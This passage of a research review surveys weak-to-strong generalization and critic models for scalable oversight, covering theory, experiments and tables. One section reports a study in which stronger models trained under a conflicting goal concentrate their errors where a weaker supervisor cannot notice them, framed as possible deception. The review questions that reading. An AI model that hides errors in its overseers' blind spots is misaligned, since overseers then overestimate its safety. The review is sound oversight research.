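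Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter in 2023, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident in. It helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at about 70% to 80%. Filtering probably works better in mathematics because two wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same number, unlike wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, which are always the same.

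Shi and colleagues tested their method with two pairs of models. Meta's Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 67 billion. The table shows the PGR in percent. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the ceiling, calculated from the published scores.

| Models and test | Gap in points | Plain training | After filtering | After relabelling |
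|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 5.6 | 7.2 | 98.6 | 120.5 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 9.4 | 36.2 | 112.8 | 121.3 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 27.3 | 51.4 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8.2 | 65.9 | 119.5 | 126.8 |

In three of the four rows, the student did better than a copy trained on the correct solutions. Imperfect labels are unlikely to be better than perfect ones, so the copy's accuracy was probably too low a ceiling. One possible reason is that a strong model learns more from a chat model's detailed solutions than from the solutions in the datasets. The gaps in those rows are also small, which inflates the percentages. The DeepSeek result on GSM8K is more convincing because the gap was 27 points and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 72.9%.

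The paper also gives an accuracy of 18.2% for Llama 3 on MATH after plain training, but this doesn't fit the reported PGR, which implies about 27.2%. If the PGR is right, the full method improved accuracy by 8 points, not 17.

Most of the improvement came from filtering, and relabelling added between 7 and 22 percentage points of PGR. These figures are the best results across the thresholds the researchers tried. Choosing the best threshold requires correct answers, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, but relabelling helped at every threshold.

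Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, have also worked on the choice of training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, they argue that the most valuable examples contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can learn and a hard one that only the strong model can. The weak model labels such an example correctly because of the easy pattern, and the strong model can use the label to learn the hard one. They built an algorithm that looks for data sources with many such examples. Shi and colleagues' filter, by contrast, selects for agreement, whether or not a question contains anything difficult.

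### Correcting answers instead of labelling them

In all of these methods, the strong model learns from the weak model's labels. In Aligner, which Jiaming Ji, Yaodong Yang and others at Peking University published in 2024, the weak model instead directly modifies the strong model's output, according to Cui and colleagues. Concordia AI's example of early Chinese oversight work took this approach.

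Suppose a large model answers a question about a medicine but leaves out a dangerous interaction. A small corrector trained to look for such omissions could add the warning before the user sees the answer. This doesn't require retraining the large model, so it could also work with a model that outsiders can query but not change.

The disadvantage of correction is that the weak model determines the final answer. In weak-to-strong training, a strong student can outperform its supervisor because it can learn to disregard some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a corrector replaces a correct statement with a false one, the user gets the false one. PGR doesn't apply to correction because there is no student to compare with a ceiling, so the relevant comparison is between the strong model's answers before and after correction. Correction also reintroduces the assumption that judging an answer is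 easier than producing it.

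## Why weak-to-strong training works and where it fails

In weak-to-strong training, the student learns only from its supervisor's labels, so it is less clear than with correction how the student can become more accurate than its supervisor. Two common explanations are compatible but predict different failures.

Burns and colleagues think the weak model's labels draw out ability the strong model already has. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. On this account, a few mistakes in the labels do little harm, but training fails when the strong model lacks the relevant knowledge.

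The other explanation is that the student cannot easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. A pretrained model turns each input into a set of internal features, called its representation, and fine-tuning largely learns how to combine them. A small supervisor might mislabel film reviews because it reacts to single words. If the large student's features capture the overall opinion in a review, no simple combination of them reproduces those mistakes, so the student learns something closer to the truth. On this account, training fails when a simple combination of the student's features can reproduce the mistakes.

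### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the explanation based on mistakes into a theorem. They work at Stanford and Microsoft Research. Their theorem covers tasks in which a model predicts a number. If d(f, g) is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then under certain assumptions

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{weak}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{weak})$$

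The last term, the misfit, measures how much the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least this amount.

Suppose a taxi costs 10 yuan per kilometre and three rides cover 1, 2 and 2 kilometres. The correct fares are 10, 20 and 20 yuan, but the weak model labels them 19, 20 and 20. The student's only feature is distance, so it can learn only a price per kilometre. The price that best fits the labels is 11 yuan, so the student predicts 11, 22 and 22.

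- The weak model's error is (9² + 0² + 0²)/3 = 27.
- The misfit is (8² + 2² + 2²)/3 = 24.
- The student's error is (1² + 2² + 2²)/3 = 3, which is exactly 27 − 24.

The student does slightly worse than its supervisor on two rides and much better on the other. It can't copy the supervisor's big mistake, because no single price per kilometre gives 19 yuan for one kilometre and 20 for two. If the supervisor had instead overcharged by 10% on every ride, its labels would have been 11, 22 and 22. The student would have fitted them perfectly, so its misfit and its improvement would both have been zero.

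The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Training picks the function closest to the weak labels from all those the student could learn. If the truth is also one of those functions, the triangle formed by the weak labels, the student and the truth has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. The squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

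This argument needs three assumptions. First, the functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also available. This holds if engineers train only the network's last linear layer, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole network. Second, one of the available functions must be exactly right, which theorists call realizability. Third, the student must find the best possible fit, as if it had unlimited data. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in another theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the student's best available function gets closer to the truth and as the number of weak labels grows.

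The researchers tested the bound on 100 artificial tasks and on three sets of molecules whose physical properties the models had to predict. In both cases, the gain was close to the misfit. On one of the molecular datasets, they also compared students of eight weak models. All eight students had a larger error than the simple inequality allows, so the extra error terms are not negligible in practice. The best student's error, for example, was 1.07, whereas its weak model's error minus the misfit was 0.90. Still, the student with the smallest predicted error also had the smallest true error, so the formula could help an engineer choose between students. An overseer would need some correct answers to use it, because the formula includes the weak model's true error.

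In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues gave both models much less pretraining data. The larger model then learned worse features and was less accurate than its smaller supervisor. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation and not just to its size or expressive power.

### Limits set by the supervisor

Language models in these experiments usually choose between categories, so theorists need a measure of distance between probabilities. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

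$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are identical, and it generally changes when p and q swap places. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the misfit bound to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. A group including Wei Yao and Yong Liu at Renmin University of China independently obtained a similar result at about the same time.

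The Renmin group also asked how much a student can gain at most. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

$$\big|\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}, \text{student}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}, \text{weak})\big| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{weak}, \text{student})}$$

where C is a positive constant. In words, a student can be much better or much worse than its supervisor only if it disagrees with the supervisor. Training reduces exactly this disagreement, so it also limits the possible improvement. Unlike the misfit bound, this result doesn't need a convex set or realizability, but it also doesn't guarantee any improvement.

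To test it, the researchers used CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which a model picks the less harmful of two replies. Small GPT-2 and Pythia models supervised larger ones, each with 4,000 weak labels. Each student did better with a better supervisor. When the researchers trained for longer, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. GPT-2-XL even dropped below the 90.95% of GPT-2-Base, which had labelled its data. The theorem allows this, and it is a problem for real oversight because an overseer without correct answers can't easily tell when to stop training.

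Yao and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of 100 answers gets about 80 of them right. If D is KL(weak, student), the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most

$$2\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$$

on a scale from 0 to 2. A badly calibrated supervisor therefore passes its miscalibration on to a student that imitates it closely. The bound is loose, however. Even a small D of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.2, which corresponds to 0.1 on the more common scale for two-way choices. On that scale, the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models in the experiments had calibration errors of only 0.042 and 0.049. The researchers did observe that longer training brought the students' calibration closer to that of their supervisors.

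### Reverse KL as a training loss

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it can measure how far a student is from its labels in two ways. Ordinary training uses forward KL, KL(weak, student), or the closely related cross-entropy. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed reverse KL, KL(student, weak), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. Two made-up cases show the difference. The percentages are the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer.

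| Weak model | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 5% | 2.91 | 4.18 |

Reverse KL penalises a student less for being confident when the supervisor's confidence is low, and more for disagreeing when it is high. This helps as long as the supervisor's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If the supervisor is confidently wrong, reverse KL makes the problem worse, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify extreme noise and the weak model's biases.

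With reverse KL, a convex set and realizability, the student again improves by at least the misfit:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}, \text{student}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}, \text{weak}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{student}, \text{weak})$$

In experiments with GPT-2 models on harmlessness and helpfulness data, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and dataset. With the reverse losses, the student matched or beat its supervisor in 10 of the 12 and did worse in the other two, presumably because the theorem's assumptions don't hold for real language models.

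Later comparisons are less favourable to reverse losses. In Lang and colleagues' comparison, reverse KL beat plain training but wasn't the best loss on any dataset. In the Renmin group's follow-up, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six model pairs on helpfulness but lost in five of six on harmlessness. Accuracy was about 93% to 96% on harmlessness and 66% to 69% on helpfulness, so the harmlessness labels probably left less uncertainty for a reverse loss to exploit.

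Xu and colleagues therefore use the reverse loss where the supervisor is unsure and the ordinary loss elsewhere. This method, or a weighted sum of the two losses, came first or tied for first in all 12 cases. When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on helpfulness, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. On harmlessness, the improvement over ordinary cross-entropy was at most 0.9 percentage points.

### Students that resemble an average supervisor

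The main aim of Xu and colleagues' paper was to do without the convex set and realizability. They imagine training the same weak model many times on different data. Each copy makes some mistakes of its own, and these partly cancel in an average. Their result has the form

$$\text{student error} \le \text{weak error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

where each quantity is an average over possible training runs. For squared error, the remainder is

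$$\epsilon = 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s - g\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s - \bar{w}\rVert^2}$$

Here s is the student's prediction, g is the truth, and w̄ is the average prediction of all the weak models that could have produced this student. If the student matches this average, ε is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

Xu and colleagues show when a student outperforms its weak supervisor in a simple case, a linear task with fewer weak labels than input dimensions. As the student grows, it approaches the average supervisor, and its gain approaches B(1 − γ), where B measures how much the possible supervisors vary and γ is the number of labels divided by the number of dimensions. A larger student makes an improvement more certain, but not necessarily larger. If B is 1, the gain approaches 0.6 when γ is 0.4 but only 0.1 when γ is 0.9, because the student then has enough labels to imitate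 one particular supervisor closely.

The researchers approximated the average supervisor by training several weak models on separate data and combining their predictions. On Amazon product reviews, students of the combined supervisor always had a lower test loss than students of a single one. The improvement came mainly from lower variance, the part of the loss that changes from one training run to another. But most of the loss was bias, the error that remains after averaging over runs. This is discouraging for human oversight, since people also share blind spots, and adding more supervisors won't average those out.

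The analysis also helps explain why OpenAI's confidence loss often works. In the cross-entropy version of the bound, uncertainty in the student's predictions raises the limit on its error. The confidence loss lowers that limit by pushing the student towards more confident predictions, although these can still be wrong.

### Errors the supervisor cannot see

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied whether students make errors mainly where their supervisors wouldn't notice, which average accuracy doesn't show. The lead and senior authors are at Renmin University, and other co-authors are at Tencent's WeChat. Some of the team later worked on critique models.

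The researchers again used the harmlessness data, but gave the student a conflicting goal in addition to the weak labels. In the explicit version, an extra term in the loss rewarded the student whenever it preferred the harmful reply during training. In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness. The implicit version is more realistic, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be harmful.

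For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained another copy of the student on the weak harmlessness labels alone. This copy correctly answered some test questions that the student trained under the conflicting goal got wrong. They call these losses the conflict tax. They then sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, meaning that after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%.

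| | Weak model knows | Weak model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | The supervisor can notice an error | The supervisor misses an error that the student could have avoided |
| **Strong model does not know** | The supervisor can notice an error | Neither model is reliable |

The top right area is the worrying one. It contains the questions on which weak-to-strong training is supposed to help most, and Yang and colleagues argue that a well-behaved student should make sacrifices there last. Their deception score is the share of the conflict tax that falls in this area:

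$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{lost answers that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all lost answers}}$$

If the conflicting goal costs the student 100 correct answers and 35 of them are in the top right area, the score is 0.35.

In the first experiments, which used GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, all scores were around or above 0.2, and some were over 0.5. Scores rose when the student was stronger and fell when the supervisor was stronger. The pattern was the same with preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of replies, where the student saw only which reply the weak model preferred, not how confident it was. The researchers also tested Mistral-7B and several Llama models. They conclude that ability matters more than size, based on the results for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about the same number of parameters.

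Keeping only the weak model's correct, high-confidence labels didn't lower the deception scores, and giving less weight to uncertain labels had a limited effect. Putting an intermediate model between the weak model and Mistral-7B, as in OpenAI's chain of models, raised accuracy and consistently lowered the deception scores, probably because the intermediate model could correctly answer some questions that the weak one couldn't. Even so, the scores remained substantial.

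These results call for caution, partly because each experiment is a single run. With preference optimisation, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their supervisors, so part of the evidence comes from cases where weak-to-strong generalization failed. Yang and colleagues also treat any positive score as a sign of deception, but a student that made errors at random would have a positive score too. If 30% of the answers it could lose were in the top right area, random losses would give a score of about 0.3. The researchers partly address this by showing that the scores grow faster than the area as the student gets stronger.

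### Whether this is deception

Yang and colleagues suggest that the student works out what its supervisor doesn't know and makes mistakes there on purpose. That would be deception in the normal sense of trying to give someone a false belief. But their experiments only measure where the errors are, and there is a simpler explanation for that pattern.

On questions the weak model lacks the knowledge to answer, its labels are often wrong or close to 50%. A student trained on these labels will probably be less certain on those questions, even if correct labels would have made it confident. Any competing goal will change the student's least certain answers first, so many of the resulting errors will be on questions the weak model couldn't answer, even though the student can't identify which questions those are.

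Yang and colleagues give an example that fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the models should prefer a harmless reply to a list of methods. The weak model gave the harmless reply a probability of 43%. The strong model gave it 99% after training on correct labels but only 53% after training on the weak model's labels. Adding helpfulness data lowered the 53% to 30%. The researchers counted this answer as deception, although the strong model had barely favored the harmless reply before the data was added.

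The failure of the high-confidence filter is inconclusive because the filter removes the kind of examples that are difficult for the supervisor, so the student may be just as uncertain about them. Yang and colleagues also found hidden errors in students without a conflicting goal, but say that in that case they can't fully separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. The comparison with a harmlessness-only student controls for whether each answer was correct, but not for how close it was to being wrong.

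A better test would compare lost and kept answers on which the harmlessness-only student was equally certain. If the losses were still concentrated in the supervisor's blind spot, uncertainty wouldn't explain them. Even that wouldn't show intent, which would require further evidence, such as the student choosing differently when it expects the supervisor to check. "Hidden errors" is therefore a better name for what the experiments found. A supervisor that relies on its own judgment will still overestimate how safe the student is.

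### Human answers in the training data

The most general objection to weak-to-strong experiments is that the student model's pretraining data probably included human answers to similar tasks, which makes the model's ability unusually easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage.

The misfit bound doesn't answer this objection, because realizability assumes that the student can easily learn the correct answer from its features. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption relies on the power of pretraining. In the taxi example, a student whose only feature is distance could never learn a night surcharge, however good its labels were. When the student can't learn the correct answer, the error terms grow and the guarantee may no longer hold.

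Burns and colleagues' coding example suggests a reply, since a model could represent internally whether its code follows the instructions even if no human ever wrote down the answer. But the poor results on OpenAI's reward-model data suggest that this information isn't always easy to extract.

In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on artificial tasks, the students outperformed their supervisors even though the models had never read any human text, so the effect doesn't depend on remembered exam answers. This evidence is limited, however, because the models had learned their features from correct labels on closely related tasks, and in one version the researchers gave the student the ideal features. The molecular tests are somewhat more convincing because the strong model had been pretrained on a database of molecules rather than on people's answers to questions.

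Burns and colleagues also point out a difference they call imitation saliency. A superhuman model will probably have a detailed understanding of how people judge things, including their typical mistakes, while a current language model is less likely to have features that predict a particular smaller model's mistakes. This matters for the misfit bound because a student gains only from mistakes it can't copy. If the taxi student also had a feature for "rides that the supervisor overprices", it could reproduce the 19-yuan fare and gain nothing. Greater ability could therefore help a student both find the truth and imitate its supervisor.

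The Renmin group's language experiments don't test either problem. They use models pretrained on human text and tasks such as recognising a harmful reply, which people can do well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account of weak-to-strong generalization will probably have to explain how pretraining shapes a model's features, which is the subject of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). A direct test of leakage would compare two strong models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained expert-level answers to the task. If the strong model's gains largely disappeared without those answers, current PGR figures would be weak evidence about superhuman systems.

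## Models trained to criticise other models' answers

A weak supervisor's label gives only a verdict, while a critique also gives reasons that someone can check. Critiques can help with work beyond the user's ability only if finding an error is easier than producing a correct answer, because otherwise only a model that could do the work could criticise it. Checking a reported error must also be easier than finding it, or the user would have to be as skilled as the critic.

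Both conditions hold for some logic puzzles. For example, it may take a long search to find on/off settings for nine switches that satisfy a long list of rules. A critic can show that a proposed solution fails by naming just one rule it breaks, which anyone can check in seconds. Research mathematics can be much harder to criticise, as OpenAI's staff found with their model's proof for problem 2.

### The first tests at OpenAI

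In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws than reviewers without help.

Reviewers who had help might have accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

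Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to find fault with. But the models seemed to recognise some bad summaries without being able to point out what was wrong, and this gap was no smaller in larger models.

Saunders and colleagues could check the reviewers' findings against a record of the planted flaws that the reviewers didn't have. However, people wrote the flawed summaries and the reviewers had no time limit, so the result provides little evidence about overseeing a model more capable than its judges.

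*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractors, who knew what was wrong with the altered code, then rated several critiques of it. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

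CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. But it reported non-existent bugs much more often than they did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

This comes closer to a sandwiching experiment, because the reviewers missed many bugs that the researchers knew about. But the results for contractors working with CriticGPT come from code in which another contractor had already caught the bug. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether assisted reviews lead to a better model after RLHF, which they describe as the ideal but expensive test.

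They distinguish scalable oversight, which uses critiques to help a human judge, from self-correction, which uses them to improve the model's answer. In the Chinese work below, researchers either give the critiques to a model, which revises its answer, or compare the critic's verdicts with an answer key, and no human judge uses the critiques.

### Training DeepCritic

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained a critic for mathematics at Renmin University, with one co-author from Beijing Jiaotong University. Three of them had also worked on the Renmin study of hidden errors. They found that existing models mostly repeated a solution's reasoning and then approved it. To teach a small model to look harder, they proceeded as follows:

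1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, criticised one step at a time in solutions from PRM800K. In this OpenAI dataset, people have marked each step as right or wrong.
2. The same model wrote a second critique of each step. This either checked the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in the first critique. The model made 16 attempts, and the researchers picked one whose verdict matched the human label.
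3. The researchers discarded solutions for which they couldn't get a matching verdict on every step. For the rest, the large model merged the two critiques of each step into one.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about a tenth of the size, on the resulting 4,500 critiques.
5. The small model then practised on more solutions through reinforcement learning. It got a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for correctly reporting that there was none, and 0 otherwise.

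The second critiques corrected the first on a larger share of wrong steps than right ones. In the final data, the first critique had approved 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and rejected 738 of 23,706 right ones (3%). These cases gave the small model examples of a critic correcting its earlier judgement.

For the last stage, the researchers tried two datasets. One had 40,700 examples with human labels from PRM800K. The other had 14,200 examples that they labelled automatically. They cut each solution off after a given step and had a 7-billion-parameter model finish it several times. For example, step 4 counts as the first error if more than half of the attempts succeed from step 3 but none succeed from step 4 or any later step. This method replaces the human step labels but still requires the correct final answer to each problem.

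The test score is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where a is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic finds the first error and b is the share of right solutions that it approves. A critic that approves nearly everything therefore scores badly. On PRM800K, the untrained small model approved 81.7% of right solutions but found the first error in only 15.2% of wrong ones, so its F1 was 25.6%. The table shows the average F1 over six test sets, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems.

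| Critic | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 |
| DeepCritic after fine-tuning | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic after reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 63.5 |
| DeepCritic after reinforcement learning, human labels | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 |

The last model in the table, a small reasoning model with no special training as a critic, matched the version of DeepCritic that used automatic labels. When results were decided by a vote over each model's eight attempts, the best DeepCritic scored 70.5% and the small model 69.9%. Much of a model's skill as a critic in mathematics may therefore come from general reasoning ability.

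The reward in step 5 depends only on the verdict, so a critic can earn it even when its explanation is false. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square, y². A step in the solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. DeepCritic rejects the claim on the grounds that y only has to be even. But if y is 4, the numbers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which aren't even. The claim is true, although the solution doesn't properly justify it. Yang and colleagues present this critique as an example of deliberate reasoning.

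### Reference solutions and unit tests

DeepCritic first learned from a larger model. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCRIT, a method intended to work even when no better model is available to learn from. SCRIT trains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques. The researchers are at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (which is in mainland China), two research institutes in Shenzhen and Alibaba's Qwen team.

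The model often approved wrong solutions when it had nothing to compare them with, so the researchers first showed it a correct solution to the same problem. It then went through the solution under review step by step, stopped at the first error and wrote a correction. In a separate check, the model judged the correction without seeing the correct solution, and the researchers kept the critique only if it found no errors. They left the correct solution out of the training examples, so the finished critic works without one.

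About 51% of 665,000 solutions received a critique that passed the check, and the researchers trained a model on 170,000 of these critiques. The pass rate was 92% for grade-school problems but 27% for olympiad problems, so the method yields less data for the hardest problems, where a critic would be most useful.

After training, the share of deliberately wrong solutions that the model corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. When it reviewed its own solutions, the share with a correct final result rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. The model's score on a stricter version of the F1 test, which also requires a valid correction, rose from 37.8% to 45.0%.

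Most of the improvement came from the reference solutions, although Tang and colleagues describe it as improvement without external supervision. When they trained the model on critiques written without reference solutions, its F1 score levelled off at 38.7%, less than a point above the untrained model's. They also had the model insert errors into correct solutions, an automated version of OpenAI's method. This lowered the accuracy of its corrections because the errors were mostly simple and repetitive.

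In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a critic for the improvement it causes. The first and last authors are at the University of Hong Kong and the others are at ByteDance, so this is not mainland academic work. Their critic, CTRL, is a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

The researchers first fine-tuned the critic on critiques that it had written with access to the results of running the code. In the main stage, the critic writes several critiques of a program, and a separate copy of the original model revises the program once for each critique. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all unit tests, which check a program's output on known inputs. The training signal for critique i is

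$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where R is the reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. If one of four critiques leads to a working program, it scores +1.73 and the others score −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

Xie and colleagues also worked out why a critic must avoid spoiling good answers. Let c be the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a revision and w the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If p is the current share of correct answers, the next share is cp + w(1 − p). After many rounds, this settles at

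$$p^* = \frac{w}{1 - c + w}$$

The limit is 75% with their values for a strong critic (c = 0.9, w = 0.3) and 33% with their values for a weak one (c = 0.7, w = 0.15).

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the fine-tuned critic repaired 3.5% of programs but broke 3.0%. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 4.7% and broke 0.9%. Its critiques raised the success rate from 7.9% to 11.8%, and five rounds of them raised it to 16.2%.

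### Critics of more capable models

All three groups cite scalable oversight as a motivation, and an earlier title of the SCRIT paper was *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*. But SCRIT doesn't pass the capability-gap test, because none of its main experiments tests a weaker overseer against a stronger model. In those experiments, a 72-billion-parameter critic evaluates its own solutions or existing test solutions.

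Yang and colleagues tested DeepCritic on answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and Xie and colleagues tested CTRL on answers from GPT-4o. In both tests, the model being criticised was larger or more capable than the critic. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one round of criticism.

| Critic and test | Critic's base model alone | Stronger model alone | Stronger model after critique |
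|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic, MATH500 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 |
| DeepCritic, AIME 2024–25 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| CTRL, CodeContests | 7.9 | 20.6 | 23.0 |
| CTRL, LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| CTRL, MBPP+ | 77.8 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

The gap between the models in the DeepCritic rows is small. AIME, a competition for school students, has 60 problems over the two years, so the larger model went from seven correct answers to nine. Although DeepCritic had fewer parameters, it was the better critic, with an F1 of 67.1% against the larger model's 54.6%, so it wasn't clearly the weaker overseer.

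A critic can also raise these scores by solving the problem itself. When the small DeepSeek model acted as the critic, it often worked out the answer and put it in the critique. The larger model's score on MATH500 then rose to 83.4%, but Yang and colleagues listed this result separately because the critiques leaked answers. DeepCritic may sometimes do the same. In another of the paper's examples, its critique correctly states that the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5 is 1.

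On CodeContests, GPT-4o solved more than twice as many problems as the base model of CTRL's critic. CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's success rate by 2.4 points after one round and 4.8 after five. This is the best evidence in these three papers that a weaker critic can help a stronger model, and it comes from outside mainland academia. On LiveCodeBench, where the two models were less than two points apart, the untrained critic raised GPT-4o's score to 35.4%, a larger gain than CTRL produced.

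Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues also tried untrained critics of different sizes, which could see the results of running the code. A 7-billion-parameter critic lowered the success rate of a model twice its size by 9% and made no difference to a 32-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter critic raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate by 30%. The researchers concluded that critics less capable than the model they criticise usually make it worse, so they trained only the largest size.

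### An American test of weak critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the capability gap. All five authors are at Rutgers University in the United States, so their work serves as a comparison. They argue that a weak model may be able to suggest where to look again, for example at a missing condition, even if it can't reliably label or judge a complete answer.

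The first experiment involved no training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% alone and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. With the smaller model's critiques, Qwen3-8B solved 75.0%, two more problems than it solved alone. In a second pair, Phi-4-mini criticised Phi-4, which is almost four times as large. Phi-4's score rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

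The researchers emphasise larger gains over 16 attempts, where a question counts as solved if any of the final answers is correct. A real overseer would still have to know which answer was correct. Each attempt with a critique also requires the strong model to answer twice, so eight such attempts use as many strong-model answers as 16 without critiques. When the number of strong-model answers is equal, critiques still give higher scores on GPQA Diamond (86.4% to 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%) but a lower score on AIME (85.0% to 86.7%).

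Jin and colleagues also tested how much the content of a critique matters. Where possible, they picked a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused it for every attempt at that question. On GPQA Diamond, this lowered the score over 16 attempts from 90.4% to 83.3%, slightly below the score without revision. On IFEval, the score fell only from 90.8% to 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without revision. Most of the gain on IFEval may therefore come from having a second try, but the researchers didn't test revision without a critique.

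They then trained the strong model to do without the critic. They kept a critique only if it passed a relevance check and the revised answer was correct. Without showing the model the critique, they trained it to give each word of its original answer the same probability as it would after reading the critique. The loss was the reverse KL divergence between the model's predictions without the critique and those with it. After each pass through the data, the strong model wrote new answers and the weak model criticised them.

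Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On GPQA questions, Qwen3-4B improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Choosing the best pass requires correct answers to the test questions. The filter also requires correct answers to the training questions, although the method is meant for cases where reliable labels may not exist. The training results don't include a model trained directly on those answers, so it's unclear how much the weak critiques added.

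### Tasks without an answer key

DeepCritic learns from human labels for each step or from known final answers, SCRIT from reference solutions, and CTRL from unit tests. A legal opinion or a research plan has none of these. Tang and colleagues limit SCRIT to "domains with verifiable solutions". Training another version on science questions raised the accuracy of its corrections on science tests from 52.8% to 67.4%, but those questions also have known answers.

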